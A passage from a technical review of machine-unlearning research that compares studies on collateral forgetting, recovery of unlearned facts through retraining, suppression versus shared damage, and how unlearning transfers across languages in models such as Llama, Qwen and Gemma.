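However, the grokked networks started from much higher accuracy. Before unlearning, the residual network recognised 79% of the retained images at the earlier point and 100% after grokking. The drops in accuracy are therefore more informative than the final accuracies. The table gives these drops in percentage points for the residual network and the 15% forget sets. ∇τ alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, and Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights that matter most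 for the forget set.

| Method | Before grokking: forget set | Before grokking: retain set | After grokking: forget set | After grokking: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.8 | 4.0 | 29.1 | 19.0 |
| ∇τ | 29.0 | 17.4 | 52.9 | 15.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.9 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 10.3 |
| Fisher forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 0.6 |

For three of the methods, the grokked network lost less accuracy on the retain set for each point lost on the forget set. The improvement was large for Fisher forgetting. For gradient ascent, the method that the first-order calculation describes best, this ratio rose from about 0.4 to 0.65. The earlier ratio is very uncertain, because accuracy on the forget set varied by about 16 points between runs. Still, one would expect the ratio to fall when overlap drops from 0.999 to 0.43.

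The grokking comparison also cannot isolate the effect of overlap. The later networks had trained several times longer, fitted their training images perfectly, and responded more smoothly to small changes in the input. Any of these differences might help unlearning. Liang and Li write that further work is needed to establish the causal mechanism.

In their language experiment, they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU. The model as a whole did not grok, so they compared questions it had learned within 20 passes through the data, which they call "locally grokked", with questions it was still learning. They then unlearned 50 questions of one kind or the other and measured how easily they could extract the answers, where a lower score means better forgetting. Gradient ascent lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.34 for the early-learned questions and to 0.52 for the late-learned ones. Unlearning the early-learned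 questions also caused less damage, with a retain score of 0.61 against 0.56.

This is useful evidence that some facts are easier to remove than others, but the two groups contain different questions, and those a model learns early may simply be shorter or more predictable. Liang and Li report gradient overlaps only for the image classifiers, so the language-model result does not show whether easily removed facts have low overlap.

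### The same facts in different wording

A better way to test the role of sharing between facts is to keep the facts the same and change how the model learns them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) did this in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* with 862 facts about 100 invented people, mostly family relations and biographical details. They fine-tuned several copies of a model on texts that stated the same facts in different ways, then unlearned the same 100 facts from each copy.

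They saved the model at several points during unlearning and plotted the share of knowledge it was meant to keep that remained against the share of targeted knowledge that remained. The area under this curve is 1 if the targeted facts disappear without any damage to the others and 0.5 if both kinds disappear at the same rate. The table gives the area for gradient ascent.

| How the model learned the facts | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
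|---|---|---|
| One sentence for each fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings of each targeted fact, one of the others | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| One wording of each targeted fact, three of the others | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs that blend a person's facts together | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The blended paragraphs had the largest effect. A typical one mentions in a single sentence that Richard Perry is married to Parker Ross and has four children. When models had learned from such text, unlearning removed the facts they should have kept as fast as the facts they should have forgotten. When each fact had its own sentence, unlearning worked about as well as it did for facts learned one at a time. Unlearning everything about ten people, instead of scattered facts about many, raised the area for the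 blended paragraphs to about 0.55.

Subtracting task vectors gave similar results. In this method, the researchers train a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original model. The strength of the effect varied. On TOFU's author data, blended text lowered the area to 0.50 with task vectors but only to 0.58 with gradient ascent.

Wu and colleagues also provide better evidence about popularity than UNLamb does. Well-known facts appear in many wordings, and giving only the targeted facts three wordings made removing them more damaging in both models. But those facts also had three times as many training examples, so repetition alone could explain the result.

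The facts and the starting model are the same and only the training text differs, so this experiment can support a causal claim about single facts, namely that blending them together in the text makes them harder to separate later. The researchers suspect that blended facts end up with strongly correlated representations, perhaps all attached to the person's name, but they measured neither representations nor gradients. The form of the unlearning sentences could also play a part. Each was a single sentence about a single fact, a form that the models trained on blended paragraphs had not seen in fine-tuning, so gradient ascent might have damaged those models' ability to answer such sentences at all.

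### Single facts and whole domains

The best causal evidence for the gradient account comes from whole domains. Separating biology from other topics during training made removing biology less damaging, and it helped most with a method based on gradient ascent. But nobody has shown that the separated language models also have lower gradient overlap. Computing the overlap between biology and the other topics in the six existing models would settle this with little work.

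For single facts, the support is mostly correlational. The Enron results show that gradients predict a good part of the differences in damage, but Chen and colleagues unlearned hundreds of details at once. An average over so many similar facts mostly reflects what they share, so it is better evidence about the loss of a whole kind of fact than about the side effects of removing one. Dolgova and Stich saw the same broad loss when their image classifier forgot couches in general.

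A direct test would be to unlearn only the Paris fact and compare how much the loss on each other fact changes with that fact's overlap. If the gradients are equally long and the first-order result still holds after many steps, the loss on Madrid and Beijing should rise about eight times as much as the loss on "Salt contains sodium". The loss on "The capital of Spain is Beijing" should also change more than the loss on the salt fact, even though the statement is false.

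## What retraining on other facts brings back

Suppose a model has unlearned the capital of France, and further training on the capitals of Spain and Italy makes it answer "Paris" again. The new training text never mentions Paris, so the fact must have stayed in the weights. Unlearning presumably damaged or blocked something the model uses to recall all three facts, and training on two of them restored it.

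Recovering a removed fact by retraining on other facts is indirect evidence about collateral forgetting. If unlearning mostly damages what the removed fact shares with other facts, those facts should suffer too, and retraining on them should repair the damage and bring back the removed fact. But the fact could also return if unlearning had only blocked certain answers.

### Facts that nobody could guess from each other

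The inference fails if the new training text gives the forgotten fact away. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test designed to rule this out. Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.

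They used four collections:

- Major events of the 20th century and their years.
- Biology and computer-security questions from WMDP. Deeb and Roger removed questions that depend on a common skill and questions that resembled each other, which left 785 of 3,260.
- Questions from the MMLU exam, sorted into ten subject areas with little in common. The model unlearned five areas and kept the other five.
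- Random birth years for invented people, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning.

The birthdays were also used to check whether learning some of them helps a model guess the rest. A model that had not previously learned any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after training on the others, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained material. They then measured

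recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after further training) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training).

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the three collections that the model knew from pretraining. The original model was given the same training to control for the benefit of practice with multiple-choice questions. The rate somewhat overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 62%, or about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

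When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, further training still brought back a high score on the forgotten years. Protecting the retained material was therefore not what kept the facts in the model.

### Training on facts the model never unlearned

Deeb and Roger's models had also unlearned the facts used for further training. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, also tried training on the retain set alone. They used TOFU's invented authors, so they could include a model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. The table shows how easily they could extract the forgotten answers before and after this training, and the model's general usefulness before the training. All scores run from 0 to 1.

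| Llama-3.2 model and method | Extraction before | Extraction after | Usefulness before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, never saw the forget set | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 1B, gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1B, gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 3B, never saw the forget set | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 3B, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
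| 3B, gradient difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 3B, NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 3B, RMU | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

The models that had never seen the forgotten authors hardly changed, so the recovered answers came from the unlearned models' weights. In the 3B model, the two methods that reduced general usefulness also had the largest recoveries, as one would expect if further training repairs shared damage. In the 1B model, however, RMU did the least general harm but had by far the largest recovery.

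### The exception of the invented birthdays

In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on other facts mostly did not restore the unlearned birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, although it was still high after RMU. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so gradient difference and training on wrong answers had apparently removed most of the information.

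An early version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays, and with that version further training did restore the forgotten facts. The result changed when Deeb and Roger corrected this small error.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that unlearning can easily reverse. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, and both Chen and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues recovered facts about them. One difference is that TOFU has 20 questions about each author, whereas each birthday is an isolated fact. A name that the model has learned in many contexts may be harder to remove.

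### Forgetting before and after a 0.1% rise in loss

Sondej and Yang looked for a way to predict which forgetting lasts. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn computer-security facts from WMDP in 50 separate runs, then trained each resulting model on different facts from the same field. For each run, they noted when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%.

Further training reversed most of the forgetting that happened after the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, but none of the forgetting before that point. For example, if accuracy on the forgotten questions fell from 60% to 45% by that point and then to 30%, further training could bring it back to at most 45%.

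Sondej and Yang attribute this to damage to representations that many facts share. The model also uses these representations to process the new training text, so training on that text repairs them. It does not repair changes that affect only the forgotten facts.

They found the threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest one at which the rule held in these 50 runs. A lower threshold always makes the rule easier to satisfy, and at zero the rule would require only that further training not raise accuracy above its original level. The 0.1% figure may therefore not hold for other models or subjects.

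All 50 runs also used variants of Sondej and Yang's method, which filters shared directions out of the update. Standard methods are hard to test against the same rule because they cause so little forgetting within the limit. The best one Sondej and Yang tried lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

Timing could also explain part of the result, because the forgetting before the threshold happens earliest. Sondej and colleagues later found that longer runs caused more forgetting at first but had less lasting effect. Comparing runs that reach the threshold at different times would help separate the effect of timing from that of damage.

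Sondej and Yang believe that their rule explains Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, since Deeb and Roger allowed 5% disruption. But the two limits are not directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy, and a model's loss can rise well before any of its answers change.

One NPO result fits the rule reasonably well. Sondej and colleagues used NPO to unlearn biology facts from Llama-3.1-8B under a tight limit on changes to the model's predictions for ordinary text. The average probability of the correct answer fell only from 16.0% to 13.7%. Further training on related facts raised it to 14.8%, but the same training raised the original model's average to 16.8%. The gap between the two models shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 2.0, so most of this small amount of forgetting lasted. The researchers had chosen NPO's settings for their lasting effect, which makes the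 result less surprising.

### Where unlearning and further training change the weights

If further training repairs what unlearning damaged, the two should change the same parts of the model. Sondej and colleagues tested this in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the principal components of the activations that biology facts from the forget set produce at an MLP module's input. They then asked how much of a weight change ΔW falls within the top 50 of the 400 components analysed:

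share = ‖ΔW V₅₀‖² / ‖ΔW V₄₀₀‖².

Here V₅₀ and V₄₀₀ contain the first 50 and 400 components, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A change spread evenly over the 400 components would give a share of 12.5%.

The share was 34% for a simulated retraining run and 33–41% for four standard unlearning methods. In Qwen3.5-9B, it was 50–62% for both kinds of update. The top components mostly correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks" and to common words such as "the", while lower ones respond to details such as a particular virus strain. Sondej and colleagues conclude that standard unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same shared directions as further training.

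This measurement is weaker evidence than the similar percentages suggest. Weight gradients are built from activations, so training on a text changes the weights along that text's activations whether the aim is to learn or to forget. The simulated retraining used forget-set data, not independent facts, which makes some agreement almost automatic. The share also doesn't measure direction, so two updates could each put 34% of their squared norm into the top 50 components and still be at right angles. The cosine between the retraining update and the reverse of the unlearning update would show more directly whether retraining undoes unlearning.

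Chen and colleagues tested whether the location of an unlearning update is related to how much forgotten knowledge returns. They reasoned that training on retained facts can hardly move a weight if those facts produce almost no activation at its input, because the weight's gradient is then close to zero. They scored each update by how much more it affected weights important for the forget set than weights important for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for the size of the update.

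However, the further training in this comparison included the forgotten examples themselves. The score also mainly separates methods that set selected weights to zero from methods that slightly change nearly all the weights. It is much less useful for comparing gradient-based methods with each other.

### Shared damage or general suppression

Deeb and Roger describe the recovered facts as hidden, not damaged. More specifically, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning adds an "inhibitor", a mechanism that suppresses a whole group of answers, and that training on some of those answers removes the inhibitor for all of them.

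| | Shared damage | General suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Training that restores a fact | Facts that use the same representations, even if the model never unlearned them | Facts under the same suppression, even if they are otherwise unrelated |
| Effect on similar retained facts | Some loss | None, unless the suppression spreads to them |
| Forgetting without side effects | Should last | May be reversible |

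Deeb and Roger's exam results seem to favour suppression. Training on four unlearned subject areas restored accuracy in a fifth area, even though questions about electrical meters and political leaders share little except their form. If unlearning had damaged question answering in general, accuracy should also have dropped in the five retained areas, but the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy there. However, unlearning included training on those areas, which may have protected them.

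Deeb and Roger also deliberately created a case of suppression. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, which left the stored information intact. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the retained ones. Training on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83%. Further training can therefore undo suppression even when it applies only to particular people, although ordinary unlearning may work differently.

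Qian and colleagues tested their hypothesis by making Zephyr-7B unlearn three groups of WMDP questions, A, B and C, in stages. The model first unlearned A while training to keep B and C, then A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. If each stage adds an inhibitor, the first covers only A, the second covers A and B, and the third covers all three. Training on B should then remove the second and third inhibitors, so the model's knowledge of C would return while A would stay suppressed by the first.

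With RMU, training on B raised accuracy to 50% on C but only 31% on A. After ordinary RMU, the same training brought C to 46% and A to 41%. The gap between C and A was smaller with a different kind of training text, which brought A to 44%. It disappeared with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, with C at 40% and A at 42%. Qian and colleagues allow for this because a later stage might add an inhibitor for B alone, but that flexibility makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

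Shared damage would produce the same one-way pattern. In the first stage, training on B and C protects what they share with A, so the update has to change what is specific to A. In the last stage, nothing protects what the three groups share, so the update can damage it. Training on B can then repair the damage to C but not the earlier, more specific damage to A. In a simpler experiment with points on a plane, Qian and colleagues also found more recovery when the groups overlapped more, which shared damage explains directly.

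A result described in the survey *SoK* (2025) is harder to explain by shared damage. After gradient ascent, a model failed to answer a retained question when a forgotten question came before or after it in the prompt. *SoK* interprets this as the model still recognising the forgotten material and suppressing its answer in response. Damage to shared representations should affect the retained question whether or not the forgotten one is present. Still, unlearning might have distorted the vectors for the forgotten question, and attention could carry that distortion to the retained one.

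Measurements inside models also give some support to the idea that unlearning suppresses facts. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning acts mainly in later layers, and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that small changes near the output can lower test scores while internal features stay intact. But a change in the later layers could also be damage to a step the model uses to produce answers about many facts.

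These results do not distinguish between shared damage and suppression. In TOFU, training on retained facts restored forgotten ones, as shared damage predicts. In MMLU, training on unrelated unlearned subjects restored forgotten facts, as suppression predicts. A better experiment would apply both kinds of training to separate copies of the same unlearned model. For the Paris fact, one copy could be trained on capitals that the model never unlearned, and another on unlearned facts about chemistry.

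Both processes may also occur together. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then to stop reporting one feature. They scored how well the output still distinguished inputs with that feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When only the output stage could change during suppression, restoring one number in that stage raised the score from 0.50 to 0.82. The same repair gave only 0.50 when the compression stage could change equally fast. Training on the other 15 outputs alone could also weaken the hidden signal. If language models behave similarly, further training on other facts could restore some forgotten facts and erode others.

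## Unlearning in one language and testing in others

If the gradient overlaps for the Paris fact are a good guide, unlearning a fact in English should remove much of it in German and little of it in Russian. Xiang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by running unlearning, using their translations of the TOFU questions into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The results depended heavily on the language pair, the model and the unlearning method.

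### A language to learn in, one to unlearn in and one to ask in

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 200 invented authors in one language, then made it unlearn two of them in the same language or another. They asked it about those two in all five languages, and repeated the unlearning with five random pairs of authors. The unlearning used DPO, with refusals such as "I'm not certain about that" as the preferred answers. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers about the other 198 authors.

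They scored the answers with a second model that estimates whether one sentence implies another. An answer scores close to 100 if it and the correct answer imply each other, even if their wording differs. Human annotators agreed with this model's judgments 89% of the time.

Each row of the table is a separate model, trained and questioned in the same language. The five columns on the right show how many points the model lost after unlearning in each language. A minus sign means its score rose.

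| Trained and questioned in | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 90 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 3 | 86 | 10 | 8 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 95 |

Unlearning in the language a model was trained in removed nearly everything it knew about the two authors. Unlearning in English also removed more than half of this knowledge from the Turkish-trained model and almost half from the German-trained model, but it had little effect on the Russian-trained model and none on the Chinese-trained one. Unlearning in other languages lowered the English-trained model's score by at most 17 points.

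### Why a starting score near 10 says little

The table leaves out questions in languages that the model was not fine-tuned in. Before unlearning, the scores on those questions were 4 to 16, so they could not fall far. In the English-trained model, for example, unlearning in English lowered the Russian score of 15 by 9 points and the Chinese score of 14 by 4. The 95% margins are 2 and 5 points respectively, so the two falls may not differ. Some of the lost points may also have come from lucky guesses, which a model trained to refuse would stop making.

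A low score doesn't mean that the model lacks the fact, either. When Xiang and colleagues asked the English-trained model questions in German but told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could retrieve the facts from German questions but could not express them in German.

This helps explain how unlearning in English could remove so much from the Turkish-trained model, even though it scored only 11 in English. English questions already led it to facts it had learned in Turkish, and telling it to answer them in Turkish raised its score by 33 points. Across all pairs of languages, the gain from this instruction correlated with the amount of transfer (Pearson correlation of 0.50).

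Low scores can rise after unlearning. In Gemma2-9B, which the researchers used as a check, the German score of a model trained in Turkish rose from 18 to 48 after unlearning in Russian. The unlearning data could not have taught the model the answers in German, so unlearning presumably made it more likely to give answers it already had.

### Script, language family and direction

Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning transfers best between languages that share a script and a family. English and German share both. Turkish shares only the script with them, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. The clearest test of this claim uses a Qwen model that they fine-tuned in all five languages, because its scores all started between 92 and 100. The table shows how many points it lost after unlearning.

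| Unlearned in | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88 | 8 | 45 | 19 | 49 |
| Chinese | 11 | 90 | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| German | 39 | 8 | 84 | 21 | 28 |
| Russian | 13 | 7 | 13 | 85 | 11 |
| Turkish | 32 | 5 | 30 | 11 | 87 |

There is strong evidence that script affects the loss. The loss averaged 37 points between two languages in the Latin alphabet and was never below 28, while between languages in different scripts it averaged 12 and was never above 21.

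The evidence that language family matters is much weaker. Being related added about 6 or 7 points to the effect on average, both within the Latin alphabet and across scripts, but the margins of error in many cells are around 10 points. Unlearning in English affected Turkish, an unrelated language, as much as it affected German. Unlearning in Chinese lowered the Russian score about as much as unlearning in English did, although only English is related to Russian.

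Names may explain part of the script effect. An invented author's name can be spelled the same way in Turkish as in English, but it has to be transcribed in Russian or Chinese. If the model partly learns to refuse in response to a particular name, the refusal should carry over to every language that spells the name the same way. Leaving the names in Latin letters in the Russian and Chinese questions would test this. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that unlearning in English carried over to Hindi written in Latin letters but not to Hindi in its own script, which suggests that script matters more than language.

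Xiang and colleagues also report that transfer is asymmetric and that unlearning in English or Chinese, the languages best covered in pretraining, affects other languages more. In the separate models, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points, and unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by 16. However, those two models had learned the facts in different languages. In the five-language model, the same two effects were 49 and 32 points, and the gap between English and German shrank from 24 points to 6.

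In Qwen, unlearning in English transferred most strongly, lowering scores in the other languages by 30 points on average. Unlearning in Chinese lowered them by only 14, less than German or Turkish, though Chinese had no other language in the same script to raise its average. Still, unlearning in Chinese lowered each other language's score more than unlearning in that language lowered the Chinese score. This pattern disappeared in Gemma, where Chinese transferred least. Qwen was made by the Chinese company Alibaba and was probably trained on far more Chinese text than Gemma, so the amount of training data in a language may affect how strongly unlearning transfers from it. If so, the ranking of languages is specific to each model.

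### Gemma and gradient ascent

Transfer from English was much larger in Gemma. After unlearning in English, the German-trained model lost 79 of its 95 points, the Turkish-trained model lost 83 of 91, and the Russian-trained model lost 60 of 90. Even the Chinese-trained model lost 42 of 91, while the Chinese-trained Qwen model lost none.

Sharing a script was not enough for strong transfer in Gemma. In the model trained in all five languages, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 76 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered the English score by only 14 and the German score by 15. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

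The researchers also tried gradient ascent and NPO, apparently on the same Gemma models, since the starting scores are identical. The next table shows the average drop in score, measured in the language each model was trained in.

| Method | Unlearned in the training language | Unlearned in another language |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89 | 29 |
| NPO | 80 | 27 |
| Gradient ascent | 74 | 57 |

Gradient ascent removed less than the other methods in the training language, but its effect transferred about twice as much from other languages. In the Chinese-trained model, gradient ascent lowered the Chinese score by 79 points when applied in English but by only 40 when applied in Chinese.

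Xiang and colleagues describe transfer patterns as broadly consistent across methods, but this is only partly true for script. Under gradient ascent, unlearning in Russian lowered the English-trained model's score by 68 points, more than unlearning in German (61) or Turkish (46). They report scores for retained authors only for DPO on Qwen, so some of the wide transfer under gradient ascent may reflect damage to the model's knowledge of all the authors.

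### The same author in German or another author in English

In the single-gradient comparisons, the English sentence about Madrid overlapped more with the Paris fact than any translation of that fact did. With DPO, by contrast, forgetting spread more to translations of the unlearned facts than to other facts in English. When the five-language Qwen model unlearned two authors in English, it lost 45 points on those authors in German but only 3 points on the other 198 authors in English.

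The penalty for changing answers about the retained authors probably explains the difference, because a plain gradient step has no such penalty. Much of the transfer to German evidently went through something specific to the forgotten authors. If the update had reached German only through what all the authors' facts have in common, protecting similar facts could also have blocked the transfer. The penalty applied only to the unlearning language, yet answers about retained authors were almost as well preserved in the other languages. In the Turkish-trained model, unlearning in English lowered Turkish scores by 55 points on the two forgotten authors and by 2 points on the rest.

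Unlearning in several languages at once had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. Unlearning in English, German and Russian separately lowered the five-language model's Chinese score by 8, 8 and 7 points, but unlearning in all three together lowered it by 68. This resembles how the shared part of the gradients adds up over a large forget set. The combined run also trained on three times as many examples, which could account for some of the increase.

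### Changes in the late layers

Xiang and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same question before and after unlearning to find where in the model it acted. The states pointed in nearly the same direction for about the first two thirds of the layers, then diverged. The similarity between the hidden states for a question and its translation also stayed almost unchanged until the late layers. Much of the forgetting could be reversed, which supports their view that unlearning mostly suppressed the facts.

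The late divergence is weaker evidence than it seems about where the model changed. A small change in an early layer can grow as later layers process it. The cosine similarity of hidden states is also high for unrelated questions, so a high value can conceal a real difference. When the researchers plotted the two main directions of variation, the states for Chinese questions were clearly separated by layer 10.

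The late layers turn the model's internal representation into words of a particular language. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 49 points, which would not have happened if it had changed only the steps that produce English. At least some of the suppression must therefore affect steps that several languages use.

### Ten languages and a retrained model

Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, ran a similar experiment on Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model. They fine-tuned it on TOFU in English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian together, then made it unlearn two authors in one language at a time. They also trained a reference model without the data on those two authors.

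The measure is the probability of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens so that long answers are not penalised. The figures below are averages over all ten unlearning languages. "Gradient difference with penalty" is gradient difference plus a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

| Model | Forgotten authors, unlearning language | Forgotten authors, other languages | Retained authors, unlearning language | Retained authors, other languages |
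|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Retrained | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Gradient difference with penalty | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly stays in the language where it is applied. That describes NPO well, but with gradient difference, the probability of answers about the forgotten authors in other languages fell about two fifths of the way to the retrained model's level. With the added penalty, it fell about three fifths of the way. Unlearning in French with the penalty lowered the probability of the English answers from 0.98 to 0.12, close to the retrained model's 0.09.

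The methods also differ in how much forgetting they caused. Both versions of gradient difference pushed the answers in the unlearning language well below the level of the retrained model, while NPO left them above it. Comparing the methods at the same level of forgetting would show how much of the difference in transfer comes from the method itself.

The table also shows collateral forgetting directly, because it includes a retrained model for comparison. After gradient difference, answers about the retained authors scored 0.74 in the unlearning language, compared with 0.95 after retraining. Some of the damage spread to other languages, where the score fell to 0.87. The method whose unlearning transferred least to other languages also caused the least collateral damage.

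### Syntax as a predictor

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues compared the amount of transfer with three measures of linguistic distance from a database of the world's languages. Syntactic distance, which reflects features such as word order, was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.30 for the inventory of sounds and 0.12 to 0.17 for other features of pronunciation. Even syntactic distance therefore accounts for only 12–16% of the variation in transfer between language pairs.

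They did not test script as a predictor, but their results suggest that it matters. Of the ten languages, only English, French and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet. When the model unlearned in one of these three with gradient difference and answered in another, the forgotten answers had an average probability of 0.29, compared with 0.62 for all other pairs. Indonesian is not related to English or French but has a similar basic word order, so syntax may also contribute.

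Korean fits neither explanation. It differs from English in both script and word order, yet unlearning in Korean with gradient difference lowered the score for English answers to 0.29, a slightly larger drop than unlearning in French or Indonesian caused.

The evidence on asymmetry is also mixed. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues suggest that unlearning in a language with less training data can affect English more than the reverse, whereas English was the strongest source in both of Xiang and colleagues' five-language models. The direction depends on the method, as the share of the original probability that remained after unlearning shows:

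| Method | Unlearned in English, asked in another language | Unlearned in another language, asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 55% | 55% |
| Gradient difference with penalty | 46% | 33% |
| NPO | 85% | 88% |

Individual language pairs can still be asymmetric. With the penalty, unlearning in English left 38% of the original probability in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 20% in English. But one of the paper's examples seems overstated, because it describes the effect of unlearning in Arabic on Farsi as marginal when the probability fell from 0.91 to 0.41.

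### Stereotypes spread further than facts

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also made the model unlearn national stereotypes it had learned in pretraining. They turned a collection of stereotypes into multiple-choice questions, such as which of several people is "wealthy", with nationalities as the options and "Unknown" as the neutral answer. The unlearning made the stereotyped answer less likely and "Unknown" more likely.

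Training in English alone made stereotyped answers much less common in every language tested. But this task differs from unlearning a fact, because the model can succeed by learning a general habit of choosing "Unknown", which works in every language. The result therefore doesn't show that pretrained knowledge is easier to remove across languages. The model did begin to give neutral answers to unrelated questions when training did not penalize it for changing its answers to general ones.

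### Earlier experiments

The first study of unlearning across languages found almost no transfer. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, unlearned ordinary English sentences from BLOOM, a multilingual model, without fine-tuning beforehand. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token barely fell for translations of the sentences.

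The model had probably not memorised the sentences, which makes the result less surprising. Before unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter version correctly predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English forget set and 36.6% in other English sentences. Lowering the first figure mostly means making particular English words less likely, which has little effect on the words of a translation.

Choi and colleagues therefore trained on all the languages together, choosing one at random for each example. They also tested this on facts, using fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___". Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 50% to 20% in English and from 24% to 6% in five other widely used languages, while accuracy on other English facts stayed at about 47%.

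Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, studied false information that enters a model in one language. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on real English news stories mixed with versions in one of nine languages that contained invented details, then used gradient difference to remove those details. The table shows the change in how often the invented details appeared in answers when the false stories were in a language other than English. The high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text, were German, French, Chinese and Russian. The low-resource ones were Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian.

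| Unlearned in | Asked in English | Asked in high-resource languages | Asked in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −63% | smaller fall, sometimes a rise |
| Language of the false stories | +11% | little change | −84% |
| 20 other languages | +30% | +25% | +117% |

After unlearning in English alone, the model still gave nearly half as many false answers as before when asked in the language of the false stories, even though the unlearning looked successful in English. Unlearning in both English and that language removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested.

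Lu and Koehn attribute the difference to the language in which the model answered. Questions in low-resource languages often drew answers in the language of the false stories, so unlearning in that language affected them most. General damage to the model could be another reason. Unlearning only in the language of the false stories lowered accuracy on translated maths and science questions from 77% to 30% in Chinese and from 30% to 7% in Hausa, while the combined approach hardly lowered it.

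They also tried unlearning in a language closely related to that of the false stories. Unlearning in Dutch reduced the number of false answers in German by 27, but unlearning in Hindi reduced the number in Urdu by only 3. Hindi and Urdu speakers can usually understand each other, but the two languages use different scripts. This is further evidence that script matters more than language family.

### Too little transfer and too much

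Strong transfer is useful when a fact should be removed in every language but a problem when it should be removed in only one. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested both aims with six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They taught the model recent facts in ten languages and paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept. For instance, they paired a fact about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm of the same season.

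Unlearning meant for all ten languages was incomplete, and unlearning meant for only one also caused forgetting in others. General multilingual tests sometimes showed almost no harm even though the model had lost many of the paired facts it was supposed to keep.

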